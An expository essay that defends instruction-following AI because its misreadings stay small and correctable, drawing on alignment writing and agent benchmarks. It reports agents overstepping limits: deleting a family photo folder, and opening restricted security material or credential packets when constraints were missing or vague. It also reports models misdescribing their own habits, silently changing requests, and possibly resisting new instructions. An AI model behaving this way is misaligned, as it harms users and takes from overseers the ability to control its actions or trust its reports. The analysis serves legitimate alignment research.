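# Small Stakes and Correctable Errors as a Defense of Instruction-Following AI

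## What is the defense from small, correctable errors?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence do what people want. One long-standing proposal is to have an AI system learn human values and act on them. But people's values are inconsistent, so a system meant to pursue them has no definite goal. For example, someone can want two things that no single action would achieve, or answer a question differently when it is reworded.

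Supporters of the defense from small, correctable errors would aim AI at something much narrower than a person's values, such as what that person wants from the task at hand. Even those wants are somewhat inconsistent, so the AI will sometimes guess wrong. Supporters accept these errors because they think each one does little harm and the person who set the task will notice and undo it. That person is the AI's principal, meaning the person or organization it acts for.

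### Incoherent values

A person's preferences are coherent when they all fit into one ranking from best to worst. Sensible preferences can easily fail to do this. For example, someone choosing between three flats might prefer, of any two, the one that is better on at least two of rent, size and commute. From best to worst, the flats rank A, B, C on rent; B, C, A on size; and C, A, B on commute. Flat A then beats B (rent and commute), B beats C (rent and size), and C beats A (size and commute). An AI that maximizes a score u would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. Whichever flat the AI rents, the person it acts for would prefer one of the others.

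Values can also conflict without being circular, as when someone wants both to be generous and to keep their savings, and has never settled how much of one to give up for the other. They can also depend on framing. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews sixty years of behavioral research on this. People choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate", though the information is the same. They pick option A over option B in a direct choice, then rate B higher on a numerical scale. On many questions, they seem to have had no preference until someone asked, and to have formed one on the spot from whatever came to mind.

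This inconsistency matters in practice because developers use human ratings to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. Ghafouri and colleagues worked with two existing collections of such ratings. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency therefore shifts the result in a particular direction rather than averaging out, and training passes that shift on to the model.

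Part of the incoherence comes from the way researchers ask. Raters usually have to pick a winner even when they find two answers impossible to compare, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that such forced choices can make a fully rational person look irrational. Better questionnaires would not fix every problem with using preferences as a stand-in for values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists three assumptions behind that approach: that preferences represent values adequately, that being rational means satisfying as many preferences as possible, and that fitting AI to preference data is a sound way to make it safe. A preference that flips with the wording is a problem for the first assumption, and a cycle like the one with the flats is a problem for the second however carefully researchers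 collect the data.

If people make mistakes, an AI cannot learn what they want just by watching what they do and ignoring what they say. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) shows why. It splits a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which represents all the habits and biases that turn wants into actions. Behavior is then π = p(R), and an observer sees only π. For any R, some planner yields the observed behavior. This is true even of the opposite reward, −R. Define a reversed planner −p that does with any reward what p would do with its opposite. Then −p acting on −R gives the same behavior as p acting on R. For example, a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit could be someone who wants to stop and lapses by smoking, or someone who wants to smoke and lapses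 by trying to quit.

Mindermann and Armstrong found that the simpler explanation need not be the right one. The upside-down pair is about as simple as the sensible one, and some absurd pairs are among the simplest. Whatever the AI then does, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence. They propose building in "normative assumptions" about what a person wants or how they err, which no amount of observation can supply.

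### Ambitious and narrow targets

Paul Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* distinguishes two projects people have in mind when they talk about an AI that "learns what I want." In the ambitious project, the AI learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. If that person died, it could keep pursuing their goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilization people would have wanted. In the narrow project, the AI learns more immediate goals, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a particular bug without introducing new ones. It may correct errors the person would recognize as errors, but it does not take a wildly different course based on its own conclusions about what would be best for them in the long run.

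An ambitious target covers a person's or humanity's values over all long-term outcomes, while a narrow target covers only what a principal wants from a particular task. Incoherence in people's values is mainly a problem for the ambitious target. Christiano points out that this target requires answers to the questions on which people are least sure and least consistent, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. He suspects that on many such questions a person has no single underlying wish to discover. The ambitious target also requires answers on unfamiliar matters like population ethics, where most people have never formed a view.

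For the narrow project he sets a much lower bar. Where preferences are inconsistent or leave the matter open, he asks only that the AI do no worse than a human would, and that any improvements it makes be ones people would reliably recognize as improvements. This standard applies even when the request is not fully coherent. A maximizer has to find the best option, which doesn't exist for a person with cyclic preferences. But a good human assistant given a muddled request still does something, and the principal is usually content with it.

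There is some evidence that people's preferences are steadier at this scale. Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences behind many judgments where one concrete answer is clearly better than another, but expect trouble with abstract, value-laden or unfamiliar questions. However, their evidence concerns people rating text, which is different from directing an agent through a long job.

Christiano was not sure that narrow goals would be enough, because a sufficiently clever machine will be able to make much better long-term plans than humans can, and people will eventually want to use them. He argued that narrow goals can cover more than they seem to. "Remaining in effective control of the AI systems I deploy" is a fairly clear short-term goal, and an AI could pursue it with great ingenuity without resolving any of its user's conflicting intuitions. People might also use narrow assistants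 to think through the larger questions for themselves.

### Instruction-following, with a check

Seth Herd turned the narrow idea into a design goal for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can learn and reason about anything). *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (Herd, 2024) proposes that such a system's central aim should be to follow its principal's instructions as the principal meant them. Herd distinguishes this from learning values, since the system has to learn only "what you tend to mean by what you say", and nobody has to solve ethics before switching it on.

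The second half of the proposal is the check. Herd calls the full proposal "do what I mean and check", and explains it through an ideal employee. When the boss first asks for some reports, the employee repeats back which reports they will prepare, where the information will come from and when they will finish. If told to raise sales of one model, they do not do it by taking sales from another. Even if they are quite certain that the boss deep down wants a vacation, they do not clear the boss's calendar for a month without asking. If told to set up a European division, they do not spend the whole budget before the boss has seen a plan, partly because that would leave the boss unable to give different instructions later.

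In the vacation case, an AI with an ambitious target would have a reason to go ahead if it had read the boss correctly. Herd's employee would hold back even if right about the boss's deepest wish, because people dislike having such decisions made for them. The employee therefore doesn't have to settle what the boss "really" wants, which helps if, as the smoker's case suggests, there may be no fact to settle.

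Herd claims that instruction-following tolerates errors far better than value alignment does. In *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion* (2024), he argues that an approximate understanding of people is enough to follow their short-term intentions but not to act on their values. He also argues that the developer does not need to get everything right on the first try, because if the AI misreads an instruction, the principal can give another one, or stop the system and adjust it. An AI that acts on its own understanding of human values and accepts no correction will keep any flaw in that understanding.

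The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar view in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, though he worries about training giving AI strange, inhuman motives rather than about human inconsistency. He grants that if a very capable system optimizes hard enough for slightly wrong values, it could produce a world that people would find almost worthless. But that applies to an AI trusted to shape the future without accepting correction. He argues that an AI that safely follows instructions has much more "error tolerance". His argument carries over to incoherence reasonably well, since the harm in both cases depends on how far the AI pursues a faulty goal before someone can object. However, he is comparing two designs, and he still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives.

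Others have chosen the same target. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues for AI that follows both the words and the intent of its instructions and reports faithfully on what it does, without needing to love humanity. He worries most about partial success, where systems seem safe enough to deploy and "edge cases" with large effects are discovered too late. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd rates the approach as harder than he first thought, though still probably easier than value alignment. One of his reasons is that an agent intent on finishing its current instruction might resist a new one.

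### The argument and its premises

Combining these sources gives a defense with five premises. A misreading here means any choice or interpretation by the AI that differs from what the principal wanted.

1. Each misreading costs little.
2. The principal notices it.
3. It can be reversed cheaply.
4. The agent accepts the correction.
5. The correction comes before much else rests on the mistake.

If all five hold, an AI can serve its principal well on narrow tasks even if no one has a coherent theory of what the principal values.

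The first premise, bounded stakes, is that no single decision or small number of decisions can cause a large loss. Christiano formalizes this condition in *Low-stakes alignment*. Correctability means that errors can be noticed and easily reversed in time. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept and assist correction.

The premises are worth separating because they concern different things, and one can fail while the others hold. Suppose an assistant sends a blunt email to a client when its principal wanted a draft. The principal sees it within seconds and the assistant is willing to take it back, but the client has already read it. The premises can also partly substitute for one another. If a misreading is trivial enough, it hardly matters whether anyone notices, and a serious one may be tolerable if the principal catches it at once and can restore everything exactly. So the argument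 doesn't need every premise to hold at full strength, as long as the harm that remains after correction stays low overall.

Correction can also reveal what a principal wants in a way that Mindermann and Armstrong showed observation cannot. When a principal looks at the result and says "no, put that back", a sensible assistant treats the remark as better evidence of what they want than anything in their past behavior. This normative assumption is contestable, since people can be wrong when they object too. But it is modest, and most people already apply it to each other.

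Keeping errors small and correctable does not make narrow targets coherent, as *Intent alignment seems incoherent* (2025) argues against Herd. "Summarize this document" conflicts with "don't leave out anything important", and making code fast conflicts with making it easy to maintain. If the AI asks which matters more, the answer will be in ordinary language and have its own ambiguities, and at some point the AI has to stop asking and act. Herd agreed that long-term intent is pretty much incoherent, because people have few long-term intentions, but replied that following short-term instructions as the principal meant them "seems coherent".

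The defense doesn't need that reply and is stronger without it. Residual incoherence is the conflict, vagueness or instability that remains within a narrow target. The claim is that its harm is tolerable under the five premises, which is compatible with there being a great deal of it. A related objection came up in the discussion under Herd's 2025 essay, that an AI would have to understand someone's values perfectly to do perfectly what they mean, so instruction-following is value alignment after all. Herd agreed about perfection but answered that an instruction-follower can fall well short of it, because the principal can always say more and the AI can always ask. Both objections are much weaker against an AI that only has to be easy to correct than against one that has to be right, so the defense depends mainly on whether the premises are true.

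### Tidying the shared folder

Suppose a project manager tells an AI assistant to "tidy the shared project folder". She wants less clutter, but she also wants nothing lost. These aims conflict, since the surest way to lose nothing is to leave everything where it is, and she has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. She would say yes if asked whether the folder holds too much old material, but no if asked whether to get rid of it.

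Asking an AI assistant to organize files is an ordinary request. Anthropic's *Organize files by what's in them* shows the company's assistant, Claude, sorting a desktop of more than 180 items into five folders, giving progress updates along the way and a summary of the changes at the end. Users can set rules for what to keep, archive or delete, or leave those choices to Claude. Futurism reported a serious failure on the same kind of request. Nick Davidov, a developer, asked Claude to "organize" his wife's desktop, and a script it ran deleted a directory holding nearly two decades of family photos. The error was more in carrying out the request than in understanding it, since the script treated the directory as a separate, empty folder.

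In the short version of the manager's task, the folder holds sixty files and she watches the screen for five minutes. The assistant makes an archive subfolder and moves eleven old drafts into it. One is the third draft of the budget, which looks obsolete but is still used by the accountant every week. The manager sees the move and tells the assistant to leave that draft where it was. The assistant moves it back and asks whether any other old drafts are still in use, and she names one more.

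All five premises held. The misplaced file caused a few seconds of irritation, she saw it happen, moving it back restored the folder exactly, the assistant did as she asked, and nothing else depended on the new location yet. She never worked out how much clutter would be as bad as a lost file. A human assistant who did not know about the accountant would probably have moved the same draft, so the result also meets Christiano's standard.

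Now suppose the folder holds forty thousand files, and the manager types the same sentence on a Monday morning before leaving for a week's holiday. She has no check-in (a point at which she sees the work and can change or stop it) until she is back. The instruction does not say what counts as clutter, so the assistant settles on any file that nobody has opened for a year, and moves those files into an archive. On Tuesday it merges pairs of nearly identical spreadsheets, keeping the newer figures where they differ. On Wednesday it renames the remaining files according to a single scheme and updates the links between documents to match. By Thursday her colleagues are saving new work in the new structure. On Friday the drive is almost full, so the assistant deletes any archived file that looks like a duplicate of one it has kept.

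The manager comes back the following Monday to a clean folder and a one-page summary. She may find everything she needs in half the time it used to take, and never have reason to ask how the assistant defined clutter. Or the accountant may call that afternoon looking for a spreadsheet that nobody has opened since last year's audit.

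## What remains unclear or inconsistent in a single task?

The manager who asked for a tidy folder never said what counted as clutter, so her assistant decided. That was a gap-filling decision, a choice an agent makes because its instructions do not settle the matter. Even a very narrow target leaves many of these decisions. Most of them do not come from inconsistency in what the principal wants, which matters because such inconsistency affects what a correction can achieve.

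### Four kinds of gap

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to book her a hotel for a conference in Lyon and forgets to say which nights. Her request is missing information, but she knows the dates, and the agent could ask her or look in her calendar.

She also asks for somewhere "near the venue". She specifically means ten minutes on foot, but the phrase is ambiguous, and the agent books a hotel ten minutes away by tram.

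To get a staff discount on a user's booking, the agent logs in to her employer's travel account with a password it finds in her email. She would have forbidden this if she had thought of it. The booking may be exactly the one she wanted, but her instructions left out a limit on how the agent could make it.

Finally, she wants both a quiet night and to stay with her colleagues, who have chosen a hotel above a bar. These wishes conflict, and she has not decided which matters more. She has never considered whether she would pay extra for a room she can cancel, so she has no preference about that yet.

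In the first three cases she has an answer and would give it if the agent asked. Someone with perfectly consistent aims would leave the same gaps, because nobody writes everything down. Only the last case is actual incoherence, the residual kind that is tolerable according to the defense. An agent often can't tell from the request which case it is in. She might have a definite distance in mind when she writes "near the venue", or she might never have thought about how far she is willing to walk.

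### Which gaps stop the work and which do not

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, tested how agents handle the first three cases. They took 48 tasks that an agent can do with software tools, such as setting directory permissions, transcribing audio or reporting on access logs. For each task, they wrote a full version and six versions with a gap in the goal (what the agent should produce), the context (which files, people or tools it should use) or the constraints (what it may open, change or do without approval). Each of these three is ambiguous in one version and missing in another. For example, the full version of one task asks for the number of lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asks the agent to "pick a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal names the file without saying what to do with it.

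They ran five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent. It gives the model the request and the results so far, and carries out the actions the model chooses. Three attempts at each version made 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs, each limited to five minutes.

Huang and colleagues score completion and compliance separately. A run is complete if the agent produced the required result through the required steps. It is compliant if the agent broke none of the task's rules, which they check using a log of its actions. A run succeeds only if it is both complete and compliant. They always score against the full version of the task, including any rules the agent never saw. This is harsh on the agent but suits the question here, because a misreading is still a misreading even if the agent could not have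 known.

The table shows the averages over all 20 pairings of model and harness. The last column is an estimate of success if someone had answered the agents' questions.

| Version of the task | Complete | Compliant | Successful | Agent asked a question | Successful with answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
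| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Gaps in the goal mostly reduced completion, which fell by 57.2 percentage points on average, while more than nine runs in ten stayed within the rules. Gaps in the context had a similar effect, lowering completion by 51.3 points. They also increased token use the most, by about 66,600 tokens per run compared with the full version (a token is a small unit of text that a model reads or writes), perhaps because agents were comparing possible sources.

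An incomplete run could mean that the agent did little or that it did something else. Huang and colleagues examined GLM-5.3 in one harness, OpenAI's Codex. When the goal was missing, 71.7% of runs lacked the final action. When the goal was only ambiguous, 26.1% lacked it, but in 72.8% of runs the agent used a tool meant for some other result. The agent therefore guessed more often when the goal was ambiguous than when it was missing.

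Gaps in the constraints had almost the opposite effect. Completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance fell by 73.0. Agents broke a rule of the full task in 77.5% of the runs they completed with these gaps, compared with 5.6% when the gap was in the goal and 8.0% when it was in the context.

This contrast matters because the defense depends on the principal noticing mistakes. A principal whose agent misunderstood the goal usually doesn't get what they asked for, and can see that. If the agent misunderstood a limit, the result may look perfect. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote twelve reports on a website's access logs, all byte-for-byte identical. It had opened restricted security material in some of those runs but not others, and a principal reading the report could not tell which.

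However, the fall to 4.7% compliance when constraints are missing may not result only from removing them. In a scheduling task that Huang and colleagues print in full, the original request forbids opening protected profiles and "validation packets", and the tool descriptions warn that the packets expose credentials. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and the warnings, but it also tells the agent to use any validation material that appears useful. An agent that opens the packet is doing roughly what the request suggests. The instructions for writing the other tasks allow similar lines.

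The ambiguous version is better, though imperfect, evidence on this point. It keeps a general ban on clearly secret material but describes the restricted tools as part of the final submission. More than half of those runs still broke the intended rules. This setup is much like a principal giving a general rule and assuming the agent will see how it applies.

### What a question could recover

No one answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate what answers would have been worth, Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent asked something and replaced its result with the average for the same model and harness on the full version of that task. Let C be 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it did not, J the success it actually had, and F its average success on the full version. The estimate for each run is then

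(1 − C)J + CF.

This assumes that the answer gives the agent all the information it was missing, and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. It also doesn't account for any rule the agent broke before asking.

Even on these generous assumptions, answers would mainly help complete unfinished work. The success rate would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, overtaking the rate when the goal is ambiguous. It would rise from zero to 3.2% when constraints are missing. Average compliance across both kinds of constraint gap would reach only 30.1%.

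When instructions left out constraints, agents asked for clarification in only 4.9% of runs. Answers would have turned an estimated 64.8% of those runs from failure into success, but this covers only 4.2% of the failures that full instructions could have prevented. Agents have a less obvious reason to ask about a missing constraint than about a missing goal, because a request without the constraint still looks complete.

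How often an agent asks questions depends on the software harness it runs in as well as on the model. Across the six versions with gaps, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in the NullClaw harness and 3.0% of runs in OpenClaw. A principal who has learned to expect questions from a model could therefore stop getting them after a change of harness.

### Longer tasks with information removed

A typical run in those tests took only seven to ten turns. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from longer tasks, which they define as needing dozens to hundreds of sequential actions. They took the tasks from three existing collections, which cover office work in a simulated company, repairs to real software, and jobs that combine several online services. They used an AI model to identify pieces of each request that an agent would need and could not easily guess, then deleted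 one or two of them.

To test whether a missing piece of a request mattered, the researchers ran agents on the altered request several times. Of 233 altered office requests, agents failed every time on 146, had mixed results on 54, and reliably worked out the missing piece on 15. The researchers chose to remove pieces that looked important, so these results don't show how often an ordinary omission is harmless.

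They classed the remaining 18 as new tasks and left them out, because the deletion had left a different request that still made sense. For example, "find me all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find me all users". Excluding such cases is reasonable in a test of whether agents notice gaps, but people do forget to mention an age range. An agent would carry out the shorter request perfectly, with no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

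The final collection has 285 altered requests, and an agent passes if at least one of three attempts fully succeeds. On tasks that use online services, five models from late 2025 passed between 87% and 100% of the original tasks but only 39% to 47% of the altered ones. When Pu and colleagues let the agents question a simulated user who knew the missing information, Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate rose from 47% to 78%, still below the 100% it reached with full instructions.

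The models differed greatly in how often they used this opportunity. On the software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of attempts, and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts and its score did not improve, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Vague wording could mislead agents more than missing information does. In a side experiment, Pu and colleagues replaced details with phrases like "the file" and found that agents often made confident but wrong assumptions. They suggest that a gap is easier to notice when the detail is deleted completely. The AM-Bench results for goals fit this explanation, since agents asked questions more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous.

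Agents also asked fewer questions when they believed the user was busy. Across 300 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions after reading that the user was sitting with it, waiting to help, and 124 after reading that the user was a busy executive. This is sensible, since interruptions take up the user's time. But people tend to hand over long tasks because they are busy, so agents may ask least on the tasks where a wrong guess has the most time to affect later guesses.

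### Stated and unstated assumptions

An agent that does not ask can still say what it assumed, which gives the principal a chance to object. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AGENTHABIT* as one of 23 habits in which agents differ. An assumption is flagged if the agent goes ahead without asking but identifies the assumption, placeholder or uncertain fact it is using, and unflagged if the agent treats unsupported information as established. In their example of the harm, a traveler who relies on public transport books accommodation based on an agent's plan, then discovers that the plan assumed a car.

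In one study, 18 models each did 86 everyday tasks three times, with a simulated user to answer questions and give feedback. An AI judge then classified each of the 4,644 runs. The larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Google and Qwen models often filled in missing information without asking or saying so.

The models' own accounts of this habit were unreliable. Song and colleagues asked 14 of them how they typically respond when they lack information. The most common answer, at 62.1%, was that they flag their assumptions, but they did so only 35.5% of the time in the actual tasks. The other 64.5% includes runs in which the agent asked a question or left out part of the answer, so not all of it was silent guessing. The classification is also imprecise. When three people applied the rules for all 23 habits to a sample of runs, they all agreed on fewer than half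 of the labels, although the AI judge matched the majority view 83.5% of the time.

### How often a question finds the gap

Researchers created the gaps in AM-Bench and LHAW on purpose, so these benchmarks show what a gap does but not how often people leave one. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary requests. It takes 74 web tasks with fixed instructions, such as ordering food or comparing products, and has an AI model play 44 people, including experts, older adults and people working to a deadline. Each simulated person rewords the instruction, leaving out whatever someone like them might not think to mention. The agent sees only the reworded request and can ask up to five questions.

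Agents met 68.9% of the requirements with the original instructions, but only 44.1% with the rewritten ones. In 3,330 runs, they asked 609 questions, fewer than one for every five runs, and only 24% of those questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. When Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the rewritten requests did not improve, going from 43.4% to 42.1%.

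Li and colleagues examined the 1,230 cases in which an agent did worse on the rewritten request than on the original. In 17.1% of them, the agent lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent took up what the user had said but still got at least one requirement wrong, by misunderstanding it or carrying it out badly. Gaps in the request therefore seem to cause a minority of failures on tasks like these.

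Real people may leave out more than the simulated users did. A comparison with 451 people, cited by Li and colleagues, found that simulated users give more complete information at the start. Unmentioned requirements explained 22.9% of the losses for simulated older adults but only 6.2% for experts, so the people who know least about a task would rely most on the agent's guesses.

### The hidden answer key

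A test of how agents handle missing information usually needs a record of that information. Huang and colleagues use the full version of the task. The simulated user in LHAW has the original request and the deleted pieces, and if the agent asks about anything else, the user tells it to use its best judgment. Each simulated person in PersonaCUABench has a "complete checklist of what would fully satisfy you", written in advance.

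A question about the gap therefore has a correct answer. This makes the tests good measures of missing information, ambiguous wording and unstated limits, but we can learn very little from them about principals who have no settled answer. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out requests with conflicting context or several valid interpretations, and that agents will meet both in practice.

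Song and colleagues are a partial exception, because they describe what agents do without scoring it against a correct result. One of the 23 habits they study is how an agent responds when it cannot meet all of a user's requirements. When they questioned the 14 models, every answer was that the model would explain the conflict and offer an alternative. On average, the models did so in 42.8% of the cases where such a conflict arose. Some instead changed the request without saying so, or gave an answer that only appeared to satisfy it.

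This is the closest any of the four studies comes to the fourth kind of gap, but it is not very close. If no hotel within five minutes of the venue has a room under 90 euros, the researcher in Lyon can't get both the price and the location she wants, but her two wishes are still consistent with each other. She has to choose between price and distance, perhaps for the first time, and an agent that silently picks one makes that choice for her.

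These results show that a principal with perfectly coherent aims would still face a good deal of the trouble in a single task, though they cannot show how much of that trouble comes from incoherence. The defense therefore has to handle ordinary omissions as well as the inconsistency it was meant to address. Omissions are easier in one way, since a principal who knows what they wanted can recognize a mistake and say what to do instead. The estimates of what answers could recover assume a principal who can do this, so they may not apply to someone who has never made up their mind.

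A fixed answer key can also misjudge what the user wanted. In one task, a simulated older user wanted to hire a freelancer and asked the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending anything. The agent stopped before sending the offer, and the user rated it five out of five. The automatic check recorded a failure because the original instruction was to send the offer. Stops that the user had asked for made up 11.2% of the cases in which Li and colleagues found a lower score. Agents could also pass the check without fully satisfying the user. When they met every requirement on the checklist, the simulated users gave the top rating only 62.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% when the request was the original instruction.

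The experiment with compulsory questions had a similar result. GPT-6 Astra completed 58.3% of tasks such as placing an order when it was given the original instructions, but 47.2% when it had to ask something first, because the simulated users replied with constraints that were not in the instructions. By the checklist's standard, those replies interfered with the task. But Ghafouri and colleagues' review suggests that real people often form a preference only when someone asks them. If a person had given the same replies, the agent might have been right to follow them, and whether its result was an error would depend on whether the person's original instructions or later replies count.

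## How do small stakes limit the cost of misreading?

The agents in AM-Bench and LHAW often guessed wrong even when there was a right answer to find. Supporters of the defense can accept this if stakes are bounded. In 2021, Christiano formalized this condition and calculated how much an imperfect system could lose under it. His result is much more useful for an AI that makes many small decisions and gets quick feedback on them than for one that is left to do a single long task without supervision.

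### The low-stakes condition

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". What matters is the system's average behavior over periods much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. The system may do badly at first in unfamiliar situations, but its developers retrain it on those mistakes before anything irreversible occurs. An AI that could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training would not be in a low-stakes situation.

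He assumed the condition so that he could work on one part of the alignment problem, choosing a good objective to train on, and leave preventing catastrophes as a separate part. He did not expect the condition to hold everywhere, but the defense works only if it holds for the jobs people actually give to AI.

The formal version uses three quantities:

- ρ (rho) is the most that any one decision can matter.
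- k is the delay before feedback takes effect, counted in decisions. What developers learn from one decision can change the system's behavior k decisions later.
- T is the total number of decisions.

Christiano measures how much a decision matters by comparing the results of two possible choices, assuming that the AI behaves as an aligned system would from then on. A mistake that later good decisions can repair therefore matters little. When the manager's assistant archived the budget draft, an aligned assistant would have moved it back, so the mistake caused only a few seconds of irritation. If the assistant had deleted the only copy, the manager would have lost whatever the draft was worth.

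The target is a total loss that exceeds an aligned system's by at most a constant multiple of ρk√T, where T is the number of decisions. Quadrupling the number of decisions only doubles this limit, so the extra loss allowed per decision shrinks as the work goes on.

### Why the loss grows slowly

The argument is simplest when k = 1, so that feedback on each decision arrives before the next one. Let V(t) be the expected value of the final outcome if the AI acts as an aligned system would from step t onward, given everything it has already done. The decision at step t then lowers this expected value by V(t) − V(t+1).

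When we add these costs, the middle terms cancel and leave V(1) − V(T+1), the value of acting well throughout minus the value of what the AI actually did. For example, suppose a job would be worth 100 if the AI made no mistakes. A slip in the first decision lowers this to 99, the second decision is fine, and a worse slip in the third lowers it to 96. The three costs are 1, 0 and 3, which add up to the 4 points lost.

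The next step is to show that learning keeps this sum small. After each decision, developers update the model by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the model slightly in the direction indicated by the feedback. If the losses are convex, meaning roughly that they form a bowl in which every downhill path leads toward the lowest point, a known theorem limits the total extra loss to the order of ρ√T. Large adjustments make the model overreact to each piece of feedback, while small ones leave it wrong for longer. The best step size balances these two effects, and the loss from each then grows with √T. For longer delays, Christiano multiplies the limit by k.

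Neural networks do not have convex losses, so for them the last step is a heuristic rather than a proof. Christiano replies that if training can't find the best possible model, it can't find the best aligned model either, so the fair comparison is with the best model training can find. One commenter on his essay objected that people could use an alternative, such as a human, that might do better than anything training can produce. The commenter's comparison is more relevant to the defense, because Christiano's own standard for narrow targets was that the AI should do no worse than a human.

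The argument also assumes that the developers can calculate exactly how good each decision was. Christiano doesn't think they can, because the best choice often depends on facts that nobody will learn for years. He settles for a system that matches an aligned one by the best estimate available at the time. There must also be a single correct objective to estimate, which a principal with conflicting aims may not have. Another commenter pointed out that when stakes are low, the AI no longer has to behave well in unfamiliar situations immediately, but whoever gives the feedback still has to judge those situations correctly.

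### How much delay the guarantee can take

The table shows the limit for several values of k and T, with ρ = 1 and ignoring constants.

| Decisions (T) | Delay (k) | Limit on total loss (k√T) | Limit per decision | Most that could be lost anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 |
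| 100 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

With 10,000 decisions and a delay of 10, the system loses at most a tenth of what it could have lost. With a delay of 100, the limit equals the most that could be lost anyway. The guarantee is therefore empty once the delay, k, reaches the square root of the number of decisions, √T. The system may still do well beyond that point, but the theorem no longer rules out poor performance.

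The formula is also looser than necessary when losses are convex. Developers could run k separate learners in rotation, so that each gets its feedback before its next turn. Each learner would make T/k decisions and lose about ρ√(T/k), for a total of about ρ√(kT). With k = 100 and T = 10,000, the total is 1,000 instead of 10,000.

Neither formula limits losses well over short runs of decisions. In the last row of the table, an agent makes a hundred decisions, and feedback takes ten decisions to have any effect. Under the first formula, the agent could lose everything, and under the better one it could still lose about 32 out of 100. If feedback comes only when the job is finished, the worst case is possible under both.

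Strictly, k is a retraining delay, and the time between check-ins is only analogous to it. A longer gap of either kind lets an agent make more decisions on the same wrong idea. But retraining changes a model in all its later work, whereas a principal who says "leave that draft where it was" usually changes one agent's behavior in one job. The square root also depends on a learning process with many rounds of feedback. The manager with forty thousand files gives feedback once, after a week, so how often she should check is a separate calculation.

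Rare feedback weakens the guarantee even when it is prompt. In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano explains that a limit on the number of mistakes applies only while the system keeps learning from feedback. If developers train a system for a month and then release it without further training, it "may just keep messing things up, over and over again". If reviewers look at a random 1% of decisions, each mistake that counts toward the limit corresponds to about 100 bad decisions, of which reviewers catch one. A limit of ten mistakes then allows around a thousand bad decisions.

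His example shows how completely random checks can miss an error. A trainer asks an AI whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To test the answer, the trainer asks the same question about each half, 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the AI if its answers are consistent. The trainer then picks one half at random, tests it the same way, and repeats this until a single number is left, which a person checks by hand. Suppose the AI's only error is to believe that 1 is prime. Its final answer is wrong, but every consistency test passes, and the person has only a one in 8,000 chance of seeing the error, because the random choices must lead to the number 1.

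### When a few errors are too many

Because ρ is a maximum, one dangerous decision can make the guarantee useless for all the others. Suppose T is still 10,000 and k is still 10, but 9,999 of the decisions can lose at most 1 each and the other can lose 1,000. Then ρ is 1,000 and the limit is 1,000,000, although the most that could be lost is 10,999. *Online learning 3: Adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* describes this as a major challenge for efficient learning, since standard models often allow losses in proportion to the gap between the best and worst achievable outcomes. If the principal could identify the dangerous decision in advance and make it personally, the limit for the rest would return to about 1,000.

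Christiano discussed settings like this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that aligning powerful AI is extremely hard. Yudkowsky expected a trained system to learn "weird squiggles" that would make it depart from what its trainers meant on some ordinary-looking inputs. He also expected a powerful AI to produce strange inputs by itself, because any plan that achieves a difficult goal is unusual compared with a random one. Christiano replied that developers can train the system on those strange inputs as they appear until it performs well again.

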